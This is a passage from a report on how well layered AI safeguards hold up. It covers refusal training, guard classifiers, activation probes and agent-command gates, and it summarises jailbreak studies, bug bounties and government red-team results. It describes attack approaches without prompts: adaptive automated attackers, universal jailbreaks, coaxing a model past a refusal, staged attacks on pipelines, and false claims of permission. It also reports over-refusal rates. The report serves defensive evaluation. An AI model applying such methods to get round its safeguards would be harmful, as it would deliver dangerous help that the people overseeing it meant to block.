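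Finally, a developer should report false refusals for the same combinations of safeguards, because a defense can stop many attacks by refusing many requests, including harmless ones. One defense that Zhang and colleagues tested adds safety instructions to the user's message. On three Gemini models, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 11–20% to 47–91%.

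## Do the layers miss the same inputs when this is measured?

Few researchers have attacked safeguards separately, then together, and compared which attacks got through. Three studies from 2026 do part of this. Two suggest that different kinds of safeguard miss different inputs. The third, the only one with an attacker who could adapt, found no clear sign of this.

### Three questions about one stack

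Alotaibi and Ahmed published their study in August 2026 and revised it heavily in November. They separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get help with the same harmful tasks past each safeguard? To find out, a tester attacks each one separately and compares the lists of tasks on which the attacks succeeded.
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? The tester has to give both of them identical prompts.
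- What gets through the assembled stack? The tester has to attack all the safeguards at once.

The researchers tested seven safeguards on two older open models with about 7 billion weights each, Vicuna-7B, which rarely refuses, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses readily. An automated attacker tried to get help with 100 harmful tasks against each safeguard separately, using the model's output probabilities and the safeguard's decisions to revise its prompts. The researchers ran everything three times and had another language model judge the answers. They then repeated the test on Vicuna with a different automated attacker, which typically made 24 tries per task instead of 720. The table shows attack success on Vicuna for both attackers.

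| Safeguard | What it does | High-effort attacker | Low-effort attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Classifies the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual patterns of tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations from early in the model's computation | 75% | 21% |
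| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations from halfway through | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the high-effort attacker. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no measurable difference. How much each one helped depended heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter, for example, blocked every prompt from an older type of attack but none from the high-effort attacker.

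The safeguards ranked differently against the low-effort attacker. It got past the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for an attacker that made thirty times as many tries, so extra effort cannot explain the difference. It succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts with the guard and 67 of 300 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. About 81% of its attempts failed against the guard, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt, which was useless against the high-effort attacker, was the best defense against this one.

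### What two unprotected runs have in common

A correlation between the tasks on which two safeguards fail doesn't by itself show that they share weaknesses. The failures would correlate even if neither safeguard did anything, because the attacker would succeed on the easy tasks against both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured how consistently the attack succeeds and fails on the same tasks. They compared separate runs of the high-effort attacker against Vicuna with no safeguard and found an average correlation of 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, two runs would both succeed on about 67 of the 100 tasks, compared with about 55 if the runs were unrelated.

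The correlation between two safeguards suggests a shared weakness only if it exceeds this average of 0.62. Without the guard model, there were fifteen pairs, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the three comparisons behind that average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The result was the same with the low-effort attacker, though the correlations were lower. Its runs correlated with each other at 0.30, and the one pair above that exceeded it by 0.03.

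The safeguards still did not fail independently, since a correlation of 0.6 is far from zero. The experiment shows only that their failures overlapped no more than the attack would produce without the safeguards. Even the two probes, which read the same model and were trained on the same data, did not clearly overlap more than the others.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence that the guard misses different inputs, because it stopped almost every attack, and a list with three failures in 100 can't correlate strongly with most other lists. Low failure counts affected more of the Llama-2 results, since the attacker succeeded on only about 15 tasks in 100 even with no safeguard. Comparisons between unprotected Llama-2 runs gave correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too unstable to serve as a baseline. If the researchers had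 stopped after two runs, they would have had a baseline of 0.50 with no pair above it, and would have wrongly concluded that Llama-2 confirmed the Vicuna result.

Mistakes by the judging model account for little of this. When the researchers had it judge the same answers twice, the two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack. One of the researchers also labeled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones on which the judge had wavered or declined to give a verdict. With these labels, the baseline fell slightly, to 0.59, and no pair was above it.

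### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the overlap between safeguards comes from differences in task difficulty, the cause that Eckhardt and Lee identified. They measured each task's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded with no safeguard, then removed the part of the correlation that difficulty could explain. On Vicuna, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. On Llama-2, it fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounted for only 34%.

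They also fitted a model in which the chance of success depends on the safeguard and the task:

$$\log\frac{P_{d,i}}{1-P_{d,i}} = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here $P_{d,i}$ is the chance that an attack on task *i* succeeds against safeguard *d*. The number $\alpha_d$ describes how easy the safeguard is to beat, and $u_i$ describes how easy the task is. The safeguards fail independently once the task is fixed, so any correlation that the model predicts must come from differences between tasks. These differences were large. The fitted standard deviation of $u_i$ on Vicuna was 2.73, which gives

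$$\frac{2.73^2}{2.73^2+\pi^2/3} \approx 0.69$$

where $\pi^2/3$ is the variance that this kind of model assigns to chance. About 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded therefore came from the choice of task. The model predicted an average correlation of 0.49 from difficulty alone, or 83% of the observed figure.

The researchers had expected a different explanation, that the safeguards fail together because they all surround one model with shallow safety training. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't require it. To test it, researchers would have to keep the safeguards the same and vary the depth of the model's safety training.

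### When both safeguards get the same prompt

To test whether the safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts from one run of the high-effort attacker, 100 for each of the seven safeguards and 100 for the unprotected model. They gave all 800 to every safeguard.

On Vicuna, neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the model gave the same answers it would have given without them. This is why the two had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Each also had a correlation of 1 with using no safeguard at all. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

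On Vicuna, nearly all the correlations between pairs of safeguards followed from how much each safeguard changed the outcome. For the 18 pairs in which at most one safeguard changed the model's answers much, each safeguard's correlation with the unprotected model was enough to predict the pair's correlation to within 0.04. A developer who left out the unprotected model would mistake two inactive safeguards for two that share a weakness.

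Llama-2 showed the opposite problem. A block count, like a guard's share of the refusals, can be high even when the safeguard prevents little harm. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a 0.965 correlation with those from using no safeguard, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer prompts, 295, but its correlation was only 0.52, because many of the prompts it blocked would have worked otherwise.

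### Attacking the whole stack

The guard model was so effective against the high-effort attacker that it masked the other six safeguards' contribution, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without it. They predicted from the separate attacks that the six-layer stack would fail on the 47% of tasks where every layer had failed individually. When they attacked the stack, it failed on 57%. The best single layer, the aggregator, had failed on 65%, so adding the other five reduced attack success by only about 7 percentage points.

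Multiplying the six layers' separate success rates would have given about 14%, which makes the layers look much better than they are. Part of the error arises because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying the rates counts the same refusals six times.

The researchers attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the layers, but chance could explain much of it. An attacker that behaves partly at random will fail on a few different tasks each time, so each extra attack shortens the list of tasks on which every separate attack succeeded, even if the safeguards do nothing. Two runs with no safeguard both succeed on about 67% of tasks, but an attack on a stack of two useless layers would succeed on 74%. That 7-point gap is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points that the researchers measured for four pairs of weak safeguards. The prediction is unreliable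 either way, but the gap does not prove that the layers weakened each other.

None of those four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack failed on 6.3% of tasks, while its predicted failure rate was 1.3% and its best single layer failed on 5.3%.

The August version of the study had found the reverse. It predicted that the same six kinds of safeguard around Vicuna would fail together on 19% of tasks, but the attacker never found a prompt that passed all six. The attacker in the later version succeeded on most tasks. A success rate of zero can mean that the stack is strong or that the search was weak, and the August results were not enough to tell which.

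### The price in false refusals

The assembled stack refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% that Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted from separate tests. They tested Vicuna on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The model refused 8 with no safeguard, 26 with the guard model and 39 with the refusal-priming prompt. If the seven setups had refused requests independently, the prediction would have been about 81% rather than 60%, so their false refusals overlapped a good deal.

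The full stack refused 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench. Combining the safeguards added 23 refusals of requests that none of them had refused by itself, which canceled the benefit of the overlap between the layers. The layers clearly interacted here, because the result was identical in all three runs.

With all seven layers, the high-effort attacker succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, but false refusals more than tripled. Llama-2 already refused half of the harmless requests, and with all seven layers the system refused all of them.

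### Rules and judges for agent actions

In an October 2026 study, Yang tested a different kind of checkpoint, a gate that inspects each command an AI agent tries to run and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Yang collected 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that a gate should block, and gave them to one rule layer and four AI judges. The rule layer checks for text patterns that people wrote in advance. The judges were general-purpose language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

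The table shows how often selected pairs both missed a dangerous action, counting an action sent for review as caught.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Expected if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

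The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku but worked much better in combination with Opus. The rules and Opus combined missed 7 of the 560 actions, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. Haiku and Opus combined missed 29, nearly five times the number expected under the same assumption.

Yang later added a judge from another company, DeepSeek, for two of the three sets of actions, but it helped little. In the measure of equivalent layers, two independent layers score 2. When review counted as a miss, the OpenAI and DeepSeek judges together scored 1.26, pairs of the original four judges scored 1.2 to 1.4, and the rule layer with any one of those four scored 1.9 to 2.1.

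Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether sending an action for review counted as catching it. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, far more than any other layer, so its miss rate was 1.4% if review counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. Counting review as a miss is more realistic when no person is available to review the action. By that count, 32 actions got past all three Anthropic judges, 19 of those also got past the OpenAI judge, and 2 got past all four judges and the rule layer.

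These results suggest that the kind of safeguard matters more than the company behind it. But Yang does not claim to have shown independence. The planned test required the data to rule out that a miss by one layer doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, and three could not have passed with only 560 actions, even with a perfect result. Yang also tried a looser standard, but it was useless as a test because it accepted a pair of judges that clearly shared failures.

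A layer can also fail separately from the others and still be weak. On one set of 87 dangerous actions, mostly involving cloud services and user permissions, the rule layer missed 53%. Adding rules for cloud services cut its overall misses by about a fifth, but the stack caught nothing new because the judges already caught every action the new rules did. The rule layer had therefore become less useful as a complement to the judges, even though it missed fewer actions by itself.

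The separation was weaker on data from another team. Each layer missed more than half of the 558 risky pieces of code Yang tested, and the rule layer's failures were about midway between independence from the judges' failures and complete overlap with them. Shared difficulty explained most of that overlap. On the main data, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured it.

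The near-independence of rules and judges was measured on fixed collections of ordinary dangerous commands, not on commands an attacker had chosen to get past both. In the Vicuna tests, the likelihood filter blocked all of one attack's prompts and none of another's. An attacker who learned what the rules match could perhaps avoid them just as completely, leaving only the judge. A rule can also recognize a command that deletes files more easily than dangerous advice in a conversation, which can take countless forms.

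### A probe and a classifier at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues tested safeguards much closer to those that protect current chatbots. They collected about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They scored these with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second text classifier fine-tuned from a model about a third of Haiku's size. None of the three was trained on exchanges from the people who wrote these attacks.

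They compared how each pair of safeguards ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The Spearman rank correlation is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of attacks, with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of attack *i*. It equals 1 when both safeguards put the attacks in the same order. If one ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

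The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed with each other less than the two text classifiers did. All three were trained on the same kind of synthetic examples, so different training data probably doesn't explain the gap. The probe's access to activations may explain it, but so may the fact that the probe is only a weighted sum, while both classifiers are full language models.

Because of this difference, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the improvement did not come from stricter thresholds. They chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which overstates how well all the combinations work, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

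Rank correlation is only indirect evidence about joint misses. It reflects the order of all 7,000 exchanges, while a miss depends only on whether an exchange scores below the threshold. Two safeguards could rank thousands of easily caught attacks differently and still miss the same twenty. The attacks were also fixed, so nobody was searching for text that would get past both the probe and the classifier.

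### Where the studies agree and clash

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of Vicuna and Yang's study of agent actions both found that layers' separate scores poorly predict how well they work together. In Yang's study, adding a rule layer helped more than adding judges that were more accurate on their own. Around Vicuna, adding a layer to another of similar strength usually gave no benefit. Both studies also found that input difficulty explains a substantial part of the overlap in what the layers miss, but the share varies too much for either to give a figure that others could reuse. Both recommend measuring the assembled stack.

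The studies seem to disagree about whether different kinds of safeguard miss different inputs. Yang found that rules and judges do, and Cunningham and colleagues found something similar for a probe and a text classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair whose difference could be distinguished from the variation between runs of the same attack. Part of the disagreement comes from how strong the safeguards were. A layer that blocks nothing cannot catch what another layer misses, and four of the seven safeguards around Vicuna blocked almost nothing once the attacker had adapted. Yang's layers and Anthropic's each caught many of the cases in their tests, which made a comparison possible.

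The choice of attackers matters at least as much. The middle-layer probe on Vicuna caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests and none of the high-effort attacker's prompts. Tested only on the plain requests, it would have looked like a useful second layer. Anthropic's probe may not fail in the same way, because it reads every layer of a much more capable model and was trained on far more varied examples. But a low correlation between two safeguards' failures on fixed attacks cannot show that they will keep failing separately once someone attacks both.

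The agreement between Yang and the August version of the Vicuna study is weaker than it looks. Yang notes that the correlations among AI judges match the study's, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The August version used zero as its baseline, so every pair seemed to share failures. The November version shows that correlations of this size can arise with no safeguard present. Yang has no comparable baseline to show how much of the judges' overlap would appear between any two competent readers.

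### The pairing that nobody has measured

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measures how often a current frontier model's trained refusal and an output classifier miss the same inputs. The Vicuna study treats the model's refusals as the background for its seven safeguards. In Yang's study no model refuses anything, because the agent has already proposed the action. Cunningham and colleagues filtered refusals out of the attacks they counted, so their results cannot show whether the classifiers would also have caught the attacks the model refused.

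The tests on Llama-2 come closest to measuring this. The high-effort attacker succeeded on 14.7% of attempts against the model's own refusals alone, and on 1.3%, or 4 in 300, when the guard model was added. The guard blocked 96% of this attacker's prompts. If its misses were independent of Llama-2's refusals, about 2 attempts in 300 would have succeeded. A difference of two is far too small to show a correlation, and the figures come from separately prepared prompts. The tests show that a classifier can add a lot of protection to a model that already refuses most attacks, but not whether the two tend to fail together.

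SecureBio tested a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but its classifiers blocked every request about evading DNA-synthesis checks, so those results can't show whether the classifiers and trained refusal miss the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same problem with the guard model and consider it unsolved. Their method works less well for the companies that most need the measurement, because those companies have strong safeguards.

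A developer could collect joint misses by testing with attacks known to defeat one layer and recording, for each prompt, whether the guarded model refuses and whether the classifier flags a helpful-only model's answer. The results would show whether, on those attacks, the classifier flags a smaller share of the prompts that the guarded model answers than of those it refuses.

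## How often do attackers get past both layers?

No study has measured how often a frontier model's refusals and its classifiers miss the same inputs, but bounty hunters, companies and governments have attacked the two layers together. Each success in these tests means both layers failed. The results vary widely with the attackers' skill, the time they had and the kind of answer that counted as a success.

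### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants for the first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers, and published the results in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and encountering the classifiers at least three times. From usage logs and participants' own reports, they estimate that the group spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

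Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the program they could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed and try once more. An automated grader gave points for specific pieces of information, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because of the programming error that let text through after a flag. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports combined. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different choice of questions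 could have changed the result considerably.

The nine best reports probably overstate what the attackers obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring ones mostly exploited the grader, earning points for material that was much less useful than a helpful-only model's answer. On the other hand, the prototype refused far more harmless requests than a public service could. Anthropic also paid as soon as an answer reached half the usual detail, so participants had little reason to seek a more detailed one.

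Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's record to illustrate what partial success might be worth. That person got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project has *N* steps, each needs a fully detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one each time, the chance of getting them all is

$$0.6^N$$

which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Partial answers would raise these figures, and so would any link between the steps. An attack that works on one question often works on similar ones, and a universal jailbreak is the extreme case, in which getting one answer nearly guarantees the rest.

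### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge ran for a week and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 13,960 people tried it, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. Its main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. Those people account for more than 300,000 of the chats and about 3,700 of the hours.

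Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline, because the second needed substantial changes for some questions and the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

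The four winners were 1.2% of the 339 people in the main figures, or 0.03% of everyone who tried. Neither percentage is a good measure of the danger, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with others.

The contest made finding a successful attack easier in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker without expertise might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week. On a commercial service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers once it understood an attack.

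### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four later systems. Participants again had eight questions, now covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
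|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system, with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the thirteen attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail. Participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the single exchange classifier got the same result after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty got that result against the production system. The whole group spent about 1,736 hours on that system and found only one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

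Participants in the bounty also found no universal jailbreak of the cascade that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's result therefore reflected the limits of its participants as well as the strength of the safeguards.

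With so few discoveries, the ranking of the systems is also uncertain. At the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Combining the results for the newer designs gives stronger evidence that they are better. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap that large in favor of the newer designs would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

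### Why a count per query is not a probability

Most queries in a bounty are steps in developing an attack, so the last row of the table does not mean that an attack has a one-in-198,000 chance of success. An attacker may send thousands of failed variations, learn from them and arrive at a method that works almost every time. That method counts as one discovery, however many harmful answers it could produce later.

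The rate also depends on how people search and whose queries are counted. Participants attacking the production system sent about 114 queries per hour of work, which suggests that software sent many of them. If they had sent half as many and made the same discovery, the rate would have doubled with no change in the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose refusal rate was 5% or lower, because some people might have been using the free access for other purposes.

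Anthropic also changed the incentives and questions between campaigns. For the cascade and the production system, it raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and paid less for those that answered fewer questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their grading criteria, for practice. Some of these changes should have helped attackers, but the lower payments for narrower attacks may have reduced the count by discouraging people from reporting attacks that answered only six or seven questions.

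Hours of work are somewhat easier to interpret. If people make discoveries at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of at least one discovery in *H* hours is

$$1-e^{-\lambda H}$$

At a rate of one discovery per 1,736 hours, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 2% in 30 hours of work and 63% in 1,736 hours. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one discovery in about 310 hours to one in about 69,000. The formula also assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive, but the experts' success against the cascade shows that they aren't.

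Even a success rate of zero may apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. McKenzie and colleagues reported at the 2026 AAAI conference that conventional attacks never succeeded against a layered pipeline, but an attack that targeted it in stages succeeded 71% of the time.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the specialists had found one in every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information that was about as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

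The time needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. AISI compared tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes such progress to additional safety layers, including better refusal training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

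Those efforts did not extend equally to all subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the group that plays the attacker), gives a time of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company may run additional classifiers only for biology and rely on the model's own refusal for other subjects. A subject with fewer legitimate uses is also easier to block without annoying customers. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

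More recent results in cybersecurity resemble those for the best-defended biology systems. In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agentic ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably the same test.

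An expert's six or seven hours is far less than the 1,736 hours that bounty participants spent on Anthropic's production system without finding a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the systems and questions were different, but it suggests that a few experienced people can matter more than many hours. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, although a novice who obtains a finished attack doesn't have to develop one.

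Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, computing costs and the provider's ability to notice repeated failed attempts could limit attackers more than their time.

More capable models have not automatically been safer. AISI compared models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA with their resistance to attack in a public competition to attack AI agents, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if it can interpret an exchange that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

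### What companies report about their newest models

In OpenAI's most prominent jailbreak result for GPT-6 Astra, the model refused 91.5% of attempts in cybersecurity tests. This result covers only the model layer, so it doesn't show how many of the other 8.5% would also have gotten past the classifiers.

For GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI concentrated on the system around the model. It added classifiers that read the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse, and it used intensive automated testing to improve coverage of universal jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI reran the attacks from earlier testing periods and used its newest automated attackers to look for others. Rerunning old attacks can show that a repair still works, but finding weaknesses that nobody has exploited before requires a new search.

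Anthropic tested the complete Claude Fable 5 system, including its classifiers, on tasks such as writing software exploits. Mythos 5, the unrestricted version of the same model, scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because, according to Anthropic's system card, its classifiers detected the cybersecurity work and handed it to Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore removed nearly all of the new model's advantage on undisguised requests, but this doesn't measure how well they resist someone trying to evade them.

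Anthropic relied on internal and external attackers to test how well both layers held up. On June 30, 2026, three weeks after the first release, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tested the safeguards before and after that month's update and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Three weeks is a short time, and the model was offline for most of it because of the export controls.

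### Two disputed jailbreaks of Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5's release on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards, offering as evidence screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that Pliny had coaxed the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the classifiers worked separately and were unaffected. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, that the rest contained only general public information, and that a review of recent usage found no case of anyone bypassing the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

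If Anthropic is right, the attack got past one layer and never tested the other. Anthropic's safety case then depends on the classifiers, which cover only certain subjects. At launch, those included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but not psychological manipulation. On a subject with no specialized classifier, getting past the model's refusal can be enough. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its reading of the usage records from the screenshots alone.

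The bypass that Amazon researchers reported the same month got past both layers. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

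The Amazon case shows why a count of successful attacks is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated informational, however easy or widespread it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 could have been very serious, but the same output today would be rated informational because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

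A scale like this helps in deciding which findings are urgent, but it is less useful for judging how strong the safeguards are, because a technique that yields harmless material today may yield something worse from the next model. Anthropic acted accordingly when it trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique, even though it considered the bypass minor.

### What an attack costs the attacker

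An attack that gets a model to answer can still fail if it makes the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

The loss is larger than these scores suggest, because the questions are multiple choice with four options, and guessing would give 25%. If *a* is the model's accuracy under attack, the share of its advantage over guessing that survives is

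$$\frac{a-0.25}{0.742-0.25}$$

or 49% for the milder attack and 15% for the more damaging one. An attacker who used the latter would be getting answers from a model that did little better than chance on these questions. Someone without expertise would suffer most, because they could not tell which answers were wrong. An expert could catch more of the errors, but probably needs the model less.

Skilled attackers may avoid this loss of accuracy, since the answers AISI got with its universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. The loss may therefore protect more against an attacker's early attempts than against those a specialist has had time to refine.

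Many real attackers use a much simpler method and just claim to have permission. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found such claims to be common in its August 2026 study of real attackers' logs. These claims need not make the model's answers less accurate, because the request and the answer can both stay in plain language. A classifier can therefore read both easily.

A classifier cannot check whether a user's claims are true, so Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block high-risk cybersecurity work whatever the user claims. Bounties for universal jailbreaks reveal little about misuse that relies on false claims, because an attacker who wants to break into one company's network may need only a few answers and may get them by asking politely and lying about the reason.

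## Can the layers be made to fail separately, and at what cost?

A false claim of permission can get past both trained refusal and a classifier because neither can check who is asking. To reduce shared failures like this one, developers can give the two layers different information, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, check users' identities, or fix a vulnerability before many people use it. Most of these measures also reduce the help that honest users get.

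### Different signals and different suppliers

Safety engineers try to make two protection channels measure different physical quantities or use different technology and power supplies, so that one cause is less likely to disable both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, recommends this. A language model's safety layers could similarly use different signals, such as activations, images or fixed text patterns.

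The evidence is best for probes that read the model's activations. The probe tested by Cunningham and colleagues let through about 1.4% of recorded attacks when it read every layer of the model, almost matching a text classifier that needs far more compute. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers. The probe complemented the text classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether it also complements the model's own refusal.

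If a guard receives only a placeholder in place of an image, replacing it with one that can read images closes an obvious gap. However, the image-reading guard that Zhang and colleagues tested also blocked most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. In Yang's tests, fixed rules and AI judges missed different agent commands, but nobody was trying to avoid the rules. In 2025, Anthropic listed fixed rules and classifiers that read activations as layers it might add if jailbreaks became too common, and it has since adopted the activation classifiers.

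Buying the classifier from another company is a less promising way to make the layers fail separately, because a classifier's accuracy usually matters more than its model family. The developer would also have to share users' conversations with that company and coordinate every update with it.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

Trained refusal and classifiers are both meant to block answers the model can write. If developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, the model may be unable to write those answers, and an attack that gets past both layers would give the attacker little of use.

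In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might concern biological threats, about 8% of the total. In one version they removed all of these documents. In another, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but scored at about chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. They remained weak in that subject even after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

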